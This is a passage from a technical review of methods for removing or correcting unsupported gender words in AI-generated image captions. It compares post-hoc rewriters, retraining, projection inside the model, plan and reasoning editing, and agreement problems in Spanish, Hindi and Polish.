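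But LIBRA increased the error rates of the two captioners that made the fewest mistakes. Across all the captioners, error rates ranged from 3.0% to 23.6% before correction and from 3.9% to 5.7% afterwards. LIBRA seems to replace a captioner's error rate with something close to its own, so it helps only when the captioner makes more errors than LIBRA does. Idefics3, a current model, gave the wrong gender for under 1% of the COCO photographs in the test by Xiang and colleagues. Those photographs were easier, but a corrector as error-prone as LIBRA would probably add more errors to such a model's captions than it removed.

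Hirota and colleagues found that when LIBRA made OSCAR's captions worse, the photograph often gave too little evidence of gender. In one case, OSCAR's caption was "a man flying through the air while riding a skateboard", and LIBRA changed "man" to "girl". Because the image was labelled male, the original caption was counted as correct and the change as an error, although the picture didn't clearly support either word. "Person" would have been better. LIBRA was trained to recover original captions from corrupted ones, and both versions always contained a gender word, so its training never taught it to remove one. The researchers suggest neutral words as a future extension.

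LIBRA also changes words that have nothing to do with gender. Some of these changes correct mistakes, as when "a young boy holding a baseball bat" became "a young boy holding a plastic frisbee", or when a suit that was not in the picture became a jacket. Others are harmless, as when "a man standing in front of a white truck" became "a man posing", which the researchers consider equally valid. For that sentence, BLEU-4, which counts word sequences shared with the human captions, fell from 79.6 to 47.5. CLIPScore, which compares the caption with the image, rose from 74.6 to 76.7. COCO's annotators use "posing" more often for women, so BLEU-4 partly measures how closely a caption follows their habits.

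Some of LIBRA's changes remove correct information. A human caption described one photograph as a man in a uniform with a catcher's mitt. The ordinary captioner wrote "a man in a baseball uniform holding a glove", and LIBRA changed this to "a man in a blue shirt holding a glove", which is less stereotyped but also less informative. In another case, LIBRA changed "a man and a woman standing next to each other" to "a man and a child". Someone checking LIBRA's output therefore has to compare the entire caption with the photograph, whereas a filter changes only the words on its list.

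The hidden words probably explain part of this. With a fifth of the input missing, LIBRA has to replace correct words as well as wrong ones. But training on ordinary mistakes did not solve the problem. ENT, a general caption editor with no special treatment of gender, lowered NIC's rate of wrong genders only from 23.6% to 22.5%.

### Rewriting with large language models

Newer correctors try to limit unwanted changes by having one program mark the suspect words and a large language model edit the sentence around them. *HaloProbe* (2026) instructs the language model to remove only the marked objects, leave everything else unchanged, and make small local edits if the sentence no longer reads well. Gender correction could use the same instructions, with "man" or "her" as the marked word.

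The most detailed recent test concerns wrong objects in captions of drone photographs. Basak, De and Desarkar (2026), in *Fine-Grained Generative Hallucination Detection and Correction for Aerial Image Captioning*, trained a model to list the words in a caption that the photograph did not support, then had various language models correct the caption. Of the original captions, 47.9% mentioned at least one object that was not there. That share fell to 5.8% when GPT-5.2 was given a human-made list of the wrong words and no image, but only to 19.1% with the trained detector's list. Current language models can therefore make this kind of repair reliably when given the wrong words, and finding those words is harder. The detector also flagged something in about 9% of the error-free captions. In gender correction, such a false alarm could lead to the removal of a correct "woman".

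Basak and colleagues also compared editors with and without access to the photograph. In one caption, the detector had correctly marked "truck" as an error, since the vehicle was a car. Editors with the photograph changed the word to "car" or "white car", while those with only the text changed it to the vaguer "vehicle" or deleted it, leaving "a parked next to a tree". A vaguer word is sometimes the right correction for gender. An editor with only the text can safely change "man" to "person" once it is told that the gender is unsupported, but to change "man" to "woman" it needs the photograph or an instruction from someone who has seen it.

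Access to the photograph also introduced some new errors, since a model that suggests a replacement can choose the wrong one. Given the human-made list, GPT-5.2 left non-existent objects in 11.7% of captions when it saw the image, about twice the share it left when it worked from text alone. Still, people who compared 100 captions before and after correction by a smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, judged 73% of the corrections to be improvements and 4% to be harmful, and saw no change in the rest.

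Language models can also introduce gender errors when they rewrite captions. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) examined collections of COCO captions that language models had made more detailed. In one of them, FuseCap, ChatGPT had combined the human captions with the output of several image-analysis programs. Judged against the human captions, 3.2% of the enriched captions gave the wrong gender. Either ChatGPT or the programs that supplied the extra details must have introduced these errors.

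In *ProText*, Kotek, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2026) tested rewriting more directly. In April 2025 they asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite each of 640 short English texts about people as journalism or as humour. The models changed the gender in fewer than 5% of cases when the original referred to someone as "he" or "she", but when it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added a gender, and their choices followed stereotypes. For example, a nurse became "she", a doctor became "he", and a social worker became a "nice lady".

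Both models are old, and the prompts asked them to change the style, which leaves much more freedom than an instruction to correct one word. Still, these additions came from neutral captions like "a person sitting on a bench". In English, a program can guard against them by comparing the gendered words before and after the rewrite and rejecting any version that adds one without permission. The same comparison would flag the "her" that mm found in Microsoft's caption.

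## The case for changing the model instead

Editing a plan and correcting a finished sentence both leave the captioner unchanged. If it has learned that snowboarders are men, it will make the same mistake on the next photograph of a woman with a snowboard, and someone will have to catch it again. Some researchers therefore try to change the captioner so that it states a gender only when the photograph supports one.

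### Training with the person hidden

An early attempt was Equalizer, which Burns and colleagues built in 2018 by adding two penalties to a captioner's ordinary training. For one of them, they painted over the people in the training photographs. Wherever the human caption said "man" or "woman", the penalty was

| p(woman) − p(man) |

so the captioner did best by giving the two words equal probability. The other penalty applied to intact photographs. For a photograph of a woman, it was essentially

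p(man) / p(woman)

and for a photograph of a man, the reverse. If the captioner gives "man" 0.2, "woman" 0.5 and "person" 0.3 for a photograph of a woman, the penalty is 0.4. "Person" does not enter the ratio, so the captioner can still use it when in doubt.

Equalizer labelled 13% of the women as men, compared with 34% for the ordinary captioner, and the share of women labelled correctly rose from 46% to 57%. For men, the error rate stayed between 4% and 5%, but the share labelled correctly fell from 75% to 59% because Equalizer used neutral words more often.

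The penalty used when people are hidden is zero if "man" and "woman" each have a probability of 0.5 and "person" has none, so it doesn't favor avoiding a guess over guessing evenly. When Burns and colleagues painted over the people in the test photographs, Equalizer still produced about two captions with a man for every one with a woman, compared with more than three for the ordinary captioner.

Equalizer also made the rest of the caption more stereotyped, as its higher stereotype score in the LIBRA experiments showed. In an example from Hirota and colleagues, the captioner without Equalizer wrote "a man and a baby elephant standing in the water". With Equalizer, it wrote "a woman in a bikini standing next to a dog", which corrected the gender but left out the elephant and added a bikini.

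In 2025, Nair and colleagues measured the two directions of influence separately, on their scale from −100 to 100. The influence of objects and activities on the gender word was slightly lower with Equalizer, falling from 27.4 in a standard captioner of the same type to 25.5. The influence of gender on the objects and activities mentioned rose from −43.7 to −8.9. Negative scores mean less bias than in human captions, so Equalizer lost most of the standard captioner's advantage in this direction. Equalizer's extra training on photographs of men and women may explain some of the difference, but Hirota and colleagues gave their comparison captioner the same kind of extra training and still found more stereotyped wording with Equalizer. A likely reason is that the word "woman" influences the rest of the sentence more when the captioner assigns it a higher probability.

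*ViD* (Zhao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also tries to make the model rely on the person's appearance, but without retraining it. The method changes which parts of the input a vision-language model can draw on as it writes, so that the image counts for more and associations learned from text count for less. On COCO, the paper's fairness score for LLaVA rose from 0.67 to 0.998, where 1 is best. The score excludes captions that state no gender, so it cannot show whether the model has become more cautious about stating gender when a person is unclear in the image. It is also hard to interpret, because the paper's formula gives 0 for a correct gender and 1 for a wrong one, the opposite of the scale used in the results.

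### Hiding gender from the text generator

In *Masking Latent Gender Knowledge for Debiasing Image Captioning*, Yang, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) tried to stop the captioner BLIP from mentioning gender at all. They froze its weights and put a single matrix between its image network and its text generator. The matrix multiplies each of the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the photograph.

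The matrix starts as the identity matrix, which changes nothing. When a human caption contains "girl", training adjusts the matrix to make "girl" less likely and words such as "child" and "kid" more likely. Training on the other words continues as usual, and a penalty keeps the matrix close to the identity.

These safeguards were necessary. Starting from random numbers instead lowered the CIDEr score from 131 to 74, and pushing harder against gender words lowered it to 49. Gender is evidently mixed with other information in the model, so a matrix can't delete it without affecting the rest.

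Yang and colleagues say the matrix replaced more than 99% of gender words, but the share appears slightly lower in their table. The matrix scored 0.207 on their measure of gender removal, about 95% of the 0.218 scored by a word-substitution filter that replaced every listed word.

The matrix and the filter had the same aim and started from the same captioner, so comparing them helps show whether it is better to act before or after the sentence is written. On photographs with people, the ordinary captions had a CIDEr score of 132, the matrix's captions 123 and the filter's 110. Human captions contain gender words, so any neutral caption loses points, but the filter lost more than twice as many as the matrix. Part of the matrix's advantage came from its additional training on COCO and the few gender words it left in. But it also avoided some awkward results of substitution. In one example,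 the filter produced the redundant "little child", while the matrix led BLIP to drop "little" and say more about the field in the picture. Captions that a GPT model rewrote to remove gender scored much lower than those from either method, though CIDEr penalises even good rephrasing.

The matrix does not need a complete word list when in use, either. A filter misses the gender in "Jenny is holding a basketball", the researchers' example, unless someone has listed the name. When the researchers made the filter skip a random 10% of its replacements, it removed less gender than the matrix did. An operator can also turn the matrix off, or blend it with the identity matrix for a weaker effect. At a quarter of full strength, it removed some gender words with no measurable loss in caption quality.

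The main drawback of the matrix, as with any rule of always writing "person", is that it also removes correct gender words. Yang and colleagues accept this partly because "man" and "woman" can exclude non-binary people, and they acknowledge that the captions become less informative. The trade-off also gets worse as captioners improve. If a captioner rarely gets gender wrong in clear photographs, nearly all the gender words that the matrix removes from those captions are correct.

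### Removing gender only where it is unclear

BioPro, a method by Lin and colleagues, is designed to keep those words. It edits the vector that combines the photograph with the user's request before the model writes the caption, and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

To find out how the model represents gender, the researchers used 5,000 pairs of artificial images, each pair showing the same scene once with a man and once with a woman. They ran both images through the model and subtracted the vector it produced for one from the vector it produced for the other. Whatever the images share, such as a bench or the lighting, should largely cancel out, leaving a vector that mostly represents the difference in gender.

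They then put the 5,000 difference vectors side by side in a matrix D and applied singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions in a set of vectors:

D = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of U are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much of the variation in D they account for. The first k columns, Uₖ, span the "gender subspace". The main experiment seems to have used k = 2.

BioPro removes the part of a new photograph's vector h that lies in this subspace:

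h′ = (I − Uₖ Uₖᵀ) h

Here I is the identity matrix. Suppose vectors had only two numbers and the single gender direction was u = (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with h = (2, 1) has a gender component of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Subtracting 2 × u gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), whose gender component is zero. Both numbers have changed, but the part of h at right angles to u is the same as before. Real vectors have thousands of numbers, so removing two directions leaves most of the information in place. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this can still remove something useful if the model represents gender and, say, clothing along overlapping directions.

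Applied to every photograph, the projection would also weaken correct gender words. BioPro therefore first measures the size of the vector's component along the main gender direction, which tends to be larger when gender is clear. It removes the gender component only if that size is below a threshold δ. To set the threshold, the researchers used photographs that people had already labelled as clear or unclear, and fitted a curve to the sizes in each group: pₙ for unclear photographs and pₑ for clear ones. They chose the δ that maximises

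∫₀^δ pₙ(x) dx + λ ∫_δ^∞ pₑ(x) dx

The first integral is the share of unclear photographs below the threshold, and the second is the share of clear photographs above it. The weight λ sets the balance between them. Here, a larger λ should lower the threshold and protect more clear photographs, but the thresholds listed for LLaVA-1.5 rise from 6.95 to 9.72 as λ goes from 2 to 4. The weight may have been applied to the first integral instead.

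BioPro's threshold depends on how strongly the model represents gender, which can differ from how much evidence the photograph contains. If a skateboard alone produces a strong "male" signal, BioPro will leave that guess in place. BioPro is meant to correct gender that the photograph doesn't support, so it also doesn't try to fix a strong but wrong signal for a woman in plain view.

### Instruction, rewriting and projection compared

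Lin and colleagues tested BioPro on COCO photographs, of which 3,410 had the label "unsure" and 10,780 had a clear gender. They used half of each group to set the threshold and the other half for the test. They compared three ways of correcting captions from two models, LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT:

- an instruction in the prompt, before the model writes anything. One version told the model to default to neutral language when gender was not obvious, and the other told it not to infer an unclear gender from stereotypical cues.
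- LIBRA, which rewrites the finished caption.
- BioPro's projection inside the model.

The table gives reveal rates in percent, which should be low for unclear photographs and close to the unchanged model's rate for clear ones. The combined score is √(a² + b²), where a is the reveal rate for unclear photographs and b is the change in the rate for clear ones, so lower is better.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, unclear | LLaVA-1.5, clear | LLaVA-1.5, combined | LLaVA-NeXT, unclear | LLaVA-NeXT, clear | LLaVA-NeXT, combined |
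|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 36.2 | 80.3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 72.6 | 15.9 |
| Instruction: default to neutral | 21.8 | 61.8 | 28.6 | 8.3 | 48.9 | 25.1 |
| Instruction: do not infer | 16.3 | 54.9 | 30.2 | 7.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 |
| LIBRA | 64.1 | 90.2 | 64.9 | 69.0 | 93.4 | 72.1 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 | 25.7 | 12.3 | 64.1 | 14.9 |
| BioPro without threshold | 20.3 | 61.9 | 27.4 | 11.3 | 55.5 | 20.5 |

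BioPro has the best combined score for both models, and automatic measures of caption quality barely changed. But for LLaVA-NeXT it scored only one point better than no correction. On clear photographs, the threshold prevented only a little over a third of the loss of gender words for LLaVA-1.5 and half of it for LLaVA-NeXT.

The loss of gender words from captions of clear photographs looks larger when counted in captions, because the test had about three clear photographs for every unclear one. With LLaVA-1.5, BioPro removed gender from roughly 225 captions of unclear photographs and 620 captions of clear ones. The instruction to default to neutral language had a worse trade-off, removing gender from about 245 captions of unclear photographs and 990 of clear ones. Some of the words removed from captions of clear photographs may have been wrong, but the experiment measured only whether a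 caption mentioned gender, not whether the gender was correct. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding unsupported guesses could still reasonably prefer the instructions, which left the fewest such guesses.

LIBRA made captions much more likely to state a gender that the photograph didn't support. With LLaVA-NeXT, captions stated a gender for 69% of the photographs where it was unclear, up from 16%. This is probably because LIBRA was never trained to leave gender out. It also hides some of the words it receives, so a correct "person" may be removed before LIBRA starts writing.

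The table can't show whether timing alone explains why correcting before generation worked and correcting afterwards backfired, because the methods also differ in purpose. LIBRA is designed to choose the right gender, while the instructions and BioPro are meant to avoid unsupported ones. A filter or rewriter able to identify unclear photographs could have done better than anything in the table. The comparison by Yang and colleagues is better evidence on timing, because their matrix and their filter had the same purpose.

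The results for instructions do not show how well plan editing works, either, even though both act before the sentence exists. An instruction is a general rule that the model has to apply to each photograph. LLaVA-1.5 often applied it badly, stating a gender in 16% to 22% of unclear cases and dropping many gender words from clear ones. Someone who changes "man" to "person" in a plan has already made the judgment for that photograph, so the generator only has to follow the plan. An instruction such as "call the figure on the bench a person" would be much closer to an edited plan, but Lin and colleagues did not test one.

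### The guess that remains inside

Some newer models seldom state an unsupported gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, generated pictures of faceless or obscured people in 15 occupations and asked four models what each person was doing. Two Qwen models and InternVL2.5 almost always used gender-neutral terms, but LLaVA-NeXT, one of the two models in the BioPro test, called 80% of the delivery drivers and 57% of the cleaners men. The need for a method like BioPro therefore depends heavily on which captioning model is used.

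The models gave neutral answers but still had a default gender. When the researchers asked them to guess "male" or "female", all four answered "male" for at least 88% of the hairdressers, an occupation that is 92% female in the United States. For several occupations, including hairdresser, the models' middle layers associated the picture with women, but that association faded or reversed in the last layers. A version of one Qwen model without instruction training showed a milder form of this pattern, so the training that teaches models to answer politely probably did not create it.

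Marin-Llobet and colleagues also removed a gender direction from the middle layers, an edit similar to BioPro's projection. When a question then required the model to choose between "male" and "female", it output "female" less often. With the gender evidence removed and no neutral answer allowed, it defaulted to "male". The same could happen in a language like Spanish, whose grammar often forces a choice of gender.

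## Does the generator follow an edited plan?

Changing "man" to "person" in a skeleton corrects the caption only if the generator follows the change. In the test by Chandu and colleagues, a program removed "man" from every skeleton, but 7 English captions and 3 Hindi ones still contained the word for "man". The word must have come from somewhere other than the skeleton. This is leakage, and it can happen in several ways.

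### How "man" gets back in

The photograph is the most obvious source of a repeated gender error. Stage two receives the same image as stage one, so whatever made stage one predict "man" can have the same effect again. Two published captions, both generated from the skeleton "peace, harbour, heaven", show how freely the generator uses the image. For a picture of a village, it used only "peace" from the skeleton. For a waterside scene, it wrote "the peace of the river", dropping two nouns from the plan and adding one from the picture. It could restore "man" in the same way.

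The generator has also learned which words tend to occur together. In COCO's captions, "suit" often follows "a man in a", so a generator trained on them will probably give "man" a high probability when the skeleton contains "suit" and "tie". Stage one may have added those words because it had already predicted "man". Replacing "man" in the skeleton doesn't remove them, so the generator may still write "man" in the caption.

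Pronouns are a third source of leakage, because a skeleton of nouns and verbs has none to edit. If an editor changes "man" to "woman", the new noun at least indicates that the pronoun should be "her". If the editor changes it to "person", nothing in the plan favours one pronoun over another, so the generator has to rely on the photograph or on patterns learned in training. Leakage is therefore more likely when the right correction is a neutral word.

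In SkeAE, one version of the model, the decoder generates a second skeleton before the caption, so it may put "man" back even if someone has replaced it in the first skeleton. Making the decoder start from the edited words instead of predicting its own could prevent this.

### Taking the photograph away

The surest way to stop the generator from using the photograph to restore "man" is to withhold the photograph from stage two. Chandu and colleagues tried this, but their reason was that a generator that needs only a skeleton could learn from ordinary text, without millions of captioned images. They measured the effect on the CIDEr score.

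| Skeleton given to stage two | With photograph | Without photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by stage one | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Taken from the reference caption | 4.62 | 4.48 |

With predicted skeletons, removing the photograph lowered the score by about 8%. This loss is modest, since the resulting 0.91 matches the score of the best earlier captioner on this collection, which did use the photograph. With reference skeletons, the loss was only 3%, so hiding the image might lower the score less for a person who corrected the whole plan and not just the gender word.

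Removing the photograph would also cause a loss that the score does not measure. The generator could not check the plan's words against the picture, so it would be more likely to follow bad edits as well as good ones.

Nobody repeated the "man" to "person" edit without the photograph, so there is no way to tell how many of the seven English captions it would have fixed. It probably would not have fixed all of them, since "suit" and "tie" would still be in the skeleton.

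In experiments by Burns and colleagues and by Nair and colleagues, captioners still predicted gender when the people in the pictures were covered, which counts against hiding only the person as a compromise.

Selective hiding works better when the input consists of separate facts. *AGGGEN* (Xu, Dušek and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that turns facts, such as "NASA operated Apollo 8", into sentences. A plan assigns facts to each part of the text, and users can set the plan themselves. While the decoder writes one part, it cannot draw directly on facts assigned to the others. A little information could still leak, because the encoder processes all the facts together first and may mix traces of one into the numbers that represent another. A photograph has no single item to hide, because the evidence of gender is spread across the face, clothes and surroundings.

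### Stories, summaries and conversations

Other systems that write from plans have the same problem, though few researchers have measured it directly. A story generator that Peng developed with Yao and colleagues in 2019 first produced a storyline of keywords and then wrote the story. Slightly less than 80% of the keywords appeared in the stories, according to *Controllable Text Generation for Open-Domain Creativity and Fairness* (Peng, 2022). The system had produced these plans itself, and it might follow an edited plan less closely if the edit conflicted with its other evidence.

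Peng responded by developing generators that insert text around required words instead of writing from left to right. This could ensure that "person" appears in a caption, but it wouldn't keep "his" out. Counting keywords has the same limitation, since "A person with her eyes closed" would get a full score. A test of gender correction also has to count the words that should have been removed.

Text-Blueprint generates summaries that follow a plan made of question-answer pairs. When a user removes a pair, the decoder continues from the shortened plan. In one example, the first pair in the plan for the query "Why is the sky blue?" was wrong, and the summary no longer contained the error after a user removed that pair. Huot and colleagues demonstrate this with examples and leave measuring human edits to future work. They also cite an earlier experiment in which a program removed pairs whose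 answers were missing from the source documents. The summaries became more faithful to those documents, but that does not show how often they matched the edited plan.

Another version of Text-Blueprint lets users write their own questions, but the model finds the answers in the documents. Users can therefore choose the topic but have little control over what the summary says about it. With a captioning plan of this kind, a user could ask who is on the bench, but the generator would still determine whether the caption uses the word "man".

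In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) built a program that automatically edits plans for dialogue replies. One model plans a reply, an editor replaces parts of the plan, and the first model writes the reply. The plan may contain keywords, features such as how closely the reply should follow a source document, or both. They wanted replies that stay true to the document and fit the conversation. The table shows a combined score for these two qualities, from automatic measures and from people who rated 100 examples.

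| Type of plan | Automatic, unedited | Automatic, nine edits | Human, unedited | Human, nine edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.455 | 0.479 | 0.822 | 0.811 |
| Features | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Both | 0.456 | 0.481 | 0.792 | 0.776 |

The edits changed the replies enough to raise every automatic score, but people saw no overall improvement. In one case, editing the plan shortened a hesitant answer about iguanas to "yes they can range in length including their tail". The editor had learned to raise the automatic scores, which tend to be higher for short, bland replies. Neither the automatic nor the human scores measure whether a reply contained the keywords in its edited plan.

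Chawla and colleagues edit plans because they argue that changes made after a reply is written often don't fit the context. Neither they nor Chandu and colleagues tested plan editing against a system that corrects the finished text.

### How text supplied beforehand steers gender

An edited plan describes the person in the photograph. Xiang and colleagues tested whether captions of other people can also influence the gender a model mentions. Before asking for a caption, they gave each of their six vision-language models two to eight example photographs with captions. The examples showed only men, only women, or equal numbers of both.

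Examples of one gender usually increased errors about the other. With eight examples of women, the gap between the error rates for men and women shifted toward more errors about men for four of the six models on COCO and for all six on DCI. With eight examples of men, it shifted toward more errors about women for five of the six on COCO. The table gives the gap for Phi-3.5-vision on COCO, in percentage points. A negative number means a higher error rate for women.

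| Number of examples | Only men | Only women | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 2 | −0.92 | 0.28 | −0.71 |
| 4 | −2.03 | 0.75 | −1.28 |
| 6 | −2.18 | 1.43 | −1.20 |
| 8 | −1.88 | 2.14 | −0.75 |

These effects are small. On COCO, Phi gave the wrong gender for 2.25% of the women after eight examples of men, compared with 0.79% after eight examples of women. No other model had a larger difference in its error rate for women. Qwen3-VL made so few errors in captions that the examples had little effect.

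The effect was much larger in the pronoun test, where models had to favour "his" or "her". For pictures of a worker with a second person, Qwen-VL favoured the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of the women after eight examples of men, but for 9.7% after eight examples of women. Eight examples of women also reversed MiniCPM's gap for pictures of a worker with an object, from −27.5 to 27.2. The examples made almost no difference to the gap on questions whose answers did not depend on gendered words.

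Text can therefore strongly affect gender, especially the choice of pronoun, which is encouraging for plan editing. If text about strangers can do this, "woman" in a plan for the photograph itself should usually produce "her". But the examples contained no information about the person in the new photograph, so following them added errors. A captioning tool that reused its latest corrected captions as examples could carry a gender over from one photograph to the next. Standard quality checks would probably miss these errors, since CLIPScore, which compares a caption with its image, barely changed with the examples.

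Replacing the example photographs with synthetic images made from the same captions reduced the gap for three of the four models in that test, even when the researchers counted only captions that stated a gender. The example images must therefore have contributed to the effect along with the words.

### Editing a model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and this text can serve as a plan. For example, a captioner might first write that a man is sitting with his back to the camera. With an open model, someone could change "a man" to "a person" and "his" to "their", then let the model continue. Unlike a skeleton, the reasoning contains pronouns that an editor can change.

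Some image generators depend heavily on text written before the image is made. *Pixel is All You Need* (2026) tested generators on questions whose answers had to appear in the picture. When one model reasoned in words first, its picture was correct in 99% of cases where the reasoning contained the answer and in only 10% of the others. Another model, LongCat-Image-Edit, scored 20.4 when a separate program rewrote its prompts and often supplied the answer. The score fell to zero after the researchers deleted the answer from the rewritten prompts.

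Another generator in that paper, Qwen-Image-2.1, failed to use information it already had. For 140 of 150 factual questions, the researchers could read the numbers passed to the image generator as words and find the start of the right answer among the ten most likely, but the generator produced none of those answers. Information inside a system therefore does not always appear in its output. That is harder to rule out in captioning, though, because training has taught the generator to turn exactly this kind of visual information into words like "man".

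When models can work out an answer themselves, they follow edited reasoning much less reliably. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) gave 12 open models plausible but flawed reasoning on problems in areas such as mathematics, law and coding, then let them continue. They counted only cases where this reasoning pointed to a different conclusion from the model's own. To pass, a model had to argue coherently with and without the flawed reasoning, and the flawed reasoning had to change the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer. The models failed in 49.7% of cases. Qwen3-32B passed 73% of the time, and gpt-oss-120b 28%.

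Some failures were silent corrections, in which a model gave a different answer from its reasoning without explaining why. A captioner that wrote "man" after an editor had changed its plan to "person" would be doing something similar. A model could also pass if its reasoning changed and it explained why its answer differed, so the pass rate is not the share of edits that changed the answer. Models passed more often in law (70%) than in coding (24%), where a mistake is harder to reconcile with the rest of the problem. An edit to "person" may likewise be easier to follow when the photograph is unclear than when it clearly shows a man.

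Removing the original input does not always make a model follow the altered text. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models given only corrupted reasoning, without the question, could still answer correctly. This also happened when the prompt told them to refer back to that reasoning, and it was especially common in larger models. The remaining text presumably held enough information to recover the answer. Similarly, a captioning model without the photograph might recover "man" from "suit" and "tie".

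Translation is a closer comparison because the output is a sentence, not a choice between answers. In *Should We be Pedantic About Reasoning Errors in Machine Translation?*, Bao and Carpuat (2026) examined models that reason before translating from English. One model took a chick's down to be *plumilla* (a pen nib) instead of *plumón* (soft feathers), and the mistake reached the Spanish translation. Bilingual annotators judged that 84% of the confirmed reasoning errors in a small Spanish sample were reflected in the translations, compared with 41% for Urdu.

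The researchers then edited the reasoning. Small corrections had little effect on translation quality. Stronger interventions resolved more of the errors but did not consistently improve quality. The model's misreading of the English had likely caused the mistake in both the reasoning and the translation, so correcting the reasoning did not necessarily correct the translation. Similarly, a captioning model may write "man" in both the plan and the sentence because it inferred the word from the photograph each time.

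Models rarely notice edits to their reasoning, so noticing does not seem to explain why they resist them. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) warned four open models that someone might have altered their reasoning. The models detected changes only slightly more often than chance, and without the warning they did no better than chance. They often missed even the removal of half their reasoning. When told that one step had been reworded, they identified the right step only a few percent of the time. Models would probably rarely notice a change from "man" to "person".

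Editing reasoning is much harder with commercial models. Napa and colleagues could not test the leading ones because their providers do not let users supply the start of a model's reasoning. When Han and colleagues put the reasoning in a message instead, models often treated it as the user's own writing. Someone correcting captions from such a service would in practice be instructing the model rather than editing its plan.

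None of these experiments edited reasoning about gender. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) studied gender but left the reasoning as the models wrote it. It tested five open models on ambiguous questions whose correct answer was always that there was not enough information. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama3-8B's share of correct answers from 43% to 76% on one test, but lowered QwQ's from 85% to 68% on another. Some biased answers followed reasoning that contained no biased statement, and others contradicted the reasoning before them. A plan can therefore look neutral and still lead to a gendered caption.

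A model can reach a correct step in its reasoning and later abandon it. *Does Reasoning Introduce Bias?* (Wu, Nian and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that first concludes that it lacks enough information, then chooses a stereotyped answer about religion. If a model continues to reason after an edit, someone has to check the new text as well.

A correction added in a chat leaves the original "man" in the text the model reads, while an edit in place removes it, and this difference may also matter. *DIFFUPLAN* (Zhou, Xiong and Tan, 2026) compared the two methods in systems that search for answers and revise their own plans as they go. Editing in place raised the answer score by 2.44 points for a diffusion language model, which can rewrite earlier text based on what follows, but by only 0.47 for an ordinary left-to-right model. The score measured correct answers, not adherence to the plan, but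 it gives little reason to expect that deleting the old word alone would solve the problem in most current models.

### The chance that an edit works

Plan editing corrects a gender error only if the error is visible in the plan and the generator follows the edit:

P(corrected) = P(visible in plan) × P(edit followed | visible in plan)

Suppose that 100 captions give the wrong gender. The plan contains the wrong noun in 80 cases, and in the other 20 the generator adds the error later, for instance as a pronoun. An editor corrects all 80 plans, and the generator follows 80% of the edits, about the rate at which the storyline keywords appeared in the stories. The method then corrects 64 captions and leaves 36 wrong. If 95% of the errors were in the plan and the generator followed 95% of the edits, the method would correct about 90.

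The second probability has to be measured on the errors that appear in plans, not on captions in general. Strong visual cues for "man" make stage one more likely to put the word in the plan and stage two more likely to restore it after an edit. A follow rate measured on easier photographs would therefore be too high.

A program can check each caption after an edit and have the generator try again if it has not followed the plan. If each attempt has an 80% chance of following the plan, the chance that at least one of two attempts does so is 96%, which raises the total from 64 to about 77. This assumes the attempts are independent, but a photograph that causes leakage once will probably cause it again.

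A word-substitution filter with a complete list has neither problem, so plan editing can at best match it at removing unwanted words. Any advantage of plan editing must come from how well the rest of the sentence fits the new word.

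## Can a finished sentence be repaired in a language with grammatical gender?

The main argument for editing the plan is that filtering a finished sentence can break gender agreement. If a filter swaps only the noun in *un hombre sentado en un banco* ("a man sitting on a bench"), it produces *un persona sentado en un banco*. The correct caption is *una persona sentada en un banco*, because the article and participle must also agree with *persona*.

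To change *un hombre* to *una persona* in a finished caption, a program has to find every other word that agrees with the noun and put it into the right form, without changing words that agree with other nouns. It can't do this by position. In *un hombre con un sombrero rojo sentado en un banco* ("a man with a red hat sitting on a bench"), eight of the ten words are masculine, but only three should change, giving *una persona con un sombrero rojo sentada en un banco*. A rule that changed the first adjective after the noun would turn *rojo*, which describes the hat, into *roja* and leave *sentado* as it was.

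Choosing the right form also takes some knowledge of Spanish. *Joven* ("young") is the same in both genders, so it stays unchanged when *un hombre joven* becomes *una persona joven*. In other phrases the number of words changes, as when *del juez* ("of the judge") becomes *de la jueza* for a woman.

Spanish does avoid the problem of the leftover gendered pronoun in Microsoft's neutral English caption. *Su* can mean "his", "her" or "their", so *un hombre con su perro* ("a man with his dog") becomes *una persona con su perro*.

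### Neutral nouns have a gender too

Hindi has the same problem, although it didn't arise in the test by Chandu and colleagues, because *ādmī* ("man") and *vyakti* ("person") are both masculine. Starting from a woman shows the difficulty:

- *ek aurat bench par baiṭhī hai*: a woman is sitting on a bench
- *ek vyakti bench par baiṭhā hai*: a person is sitting on a bench
- *ek ādmī bench par baiṭhā hai*: a man is sitting on a bench

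A filter that swapped *aurat* ("woman") for *vyakti* ("person") would leave the feminine *baiṭhī* next to a masculine noun. The caption would need *baiṭhā*, the form also used with "man", and an adjective such as *lambī* ("tall") would have to become *lambā*. This swap would therefore have been a much better Hindi test of the claim about inflected languages.

Editing the plan doesn't remove the gendered verb either. A generator that receives "person" must also produce the masculine *baiṭhā* to write grammatical Hindi. In Polish, *osoba* ("person") is feminine whoever it refers to, so *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (Wróblewska and Żuk, 2025) avoids the term "gender-neutral language" for Polish. In French, "a professor" can become *une personne professeure*, again with feminine forms throughout.

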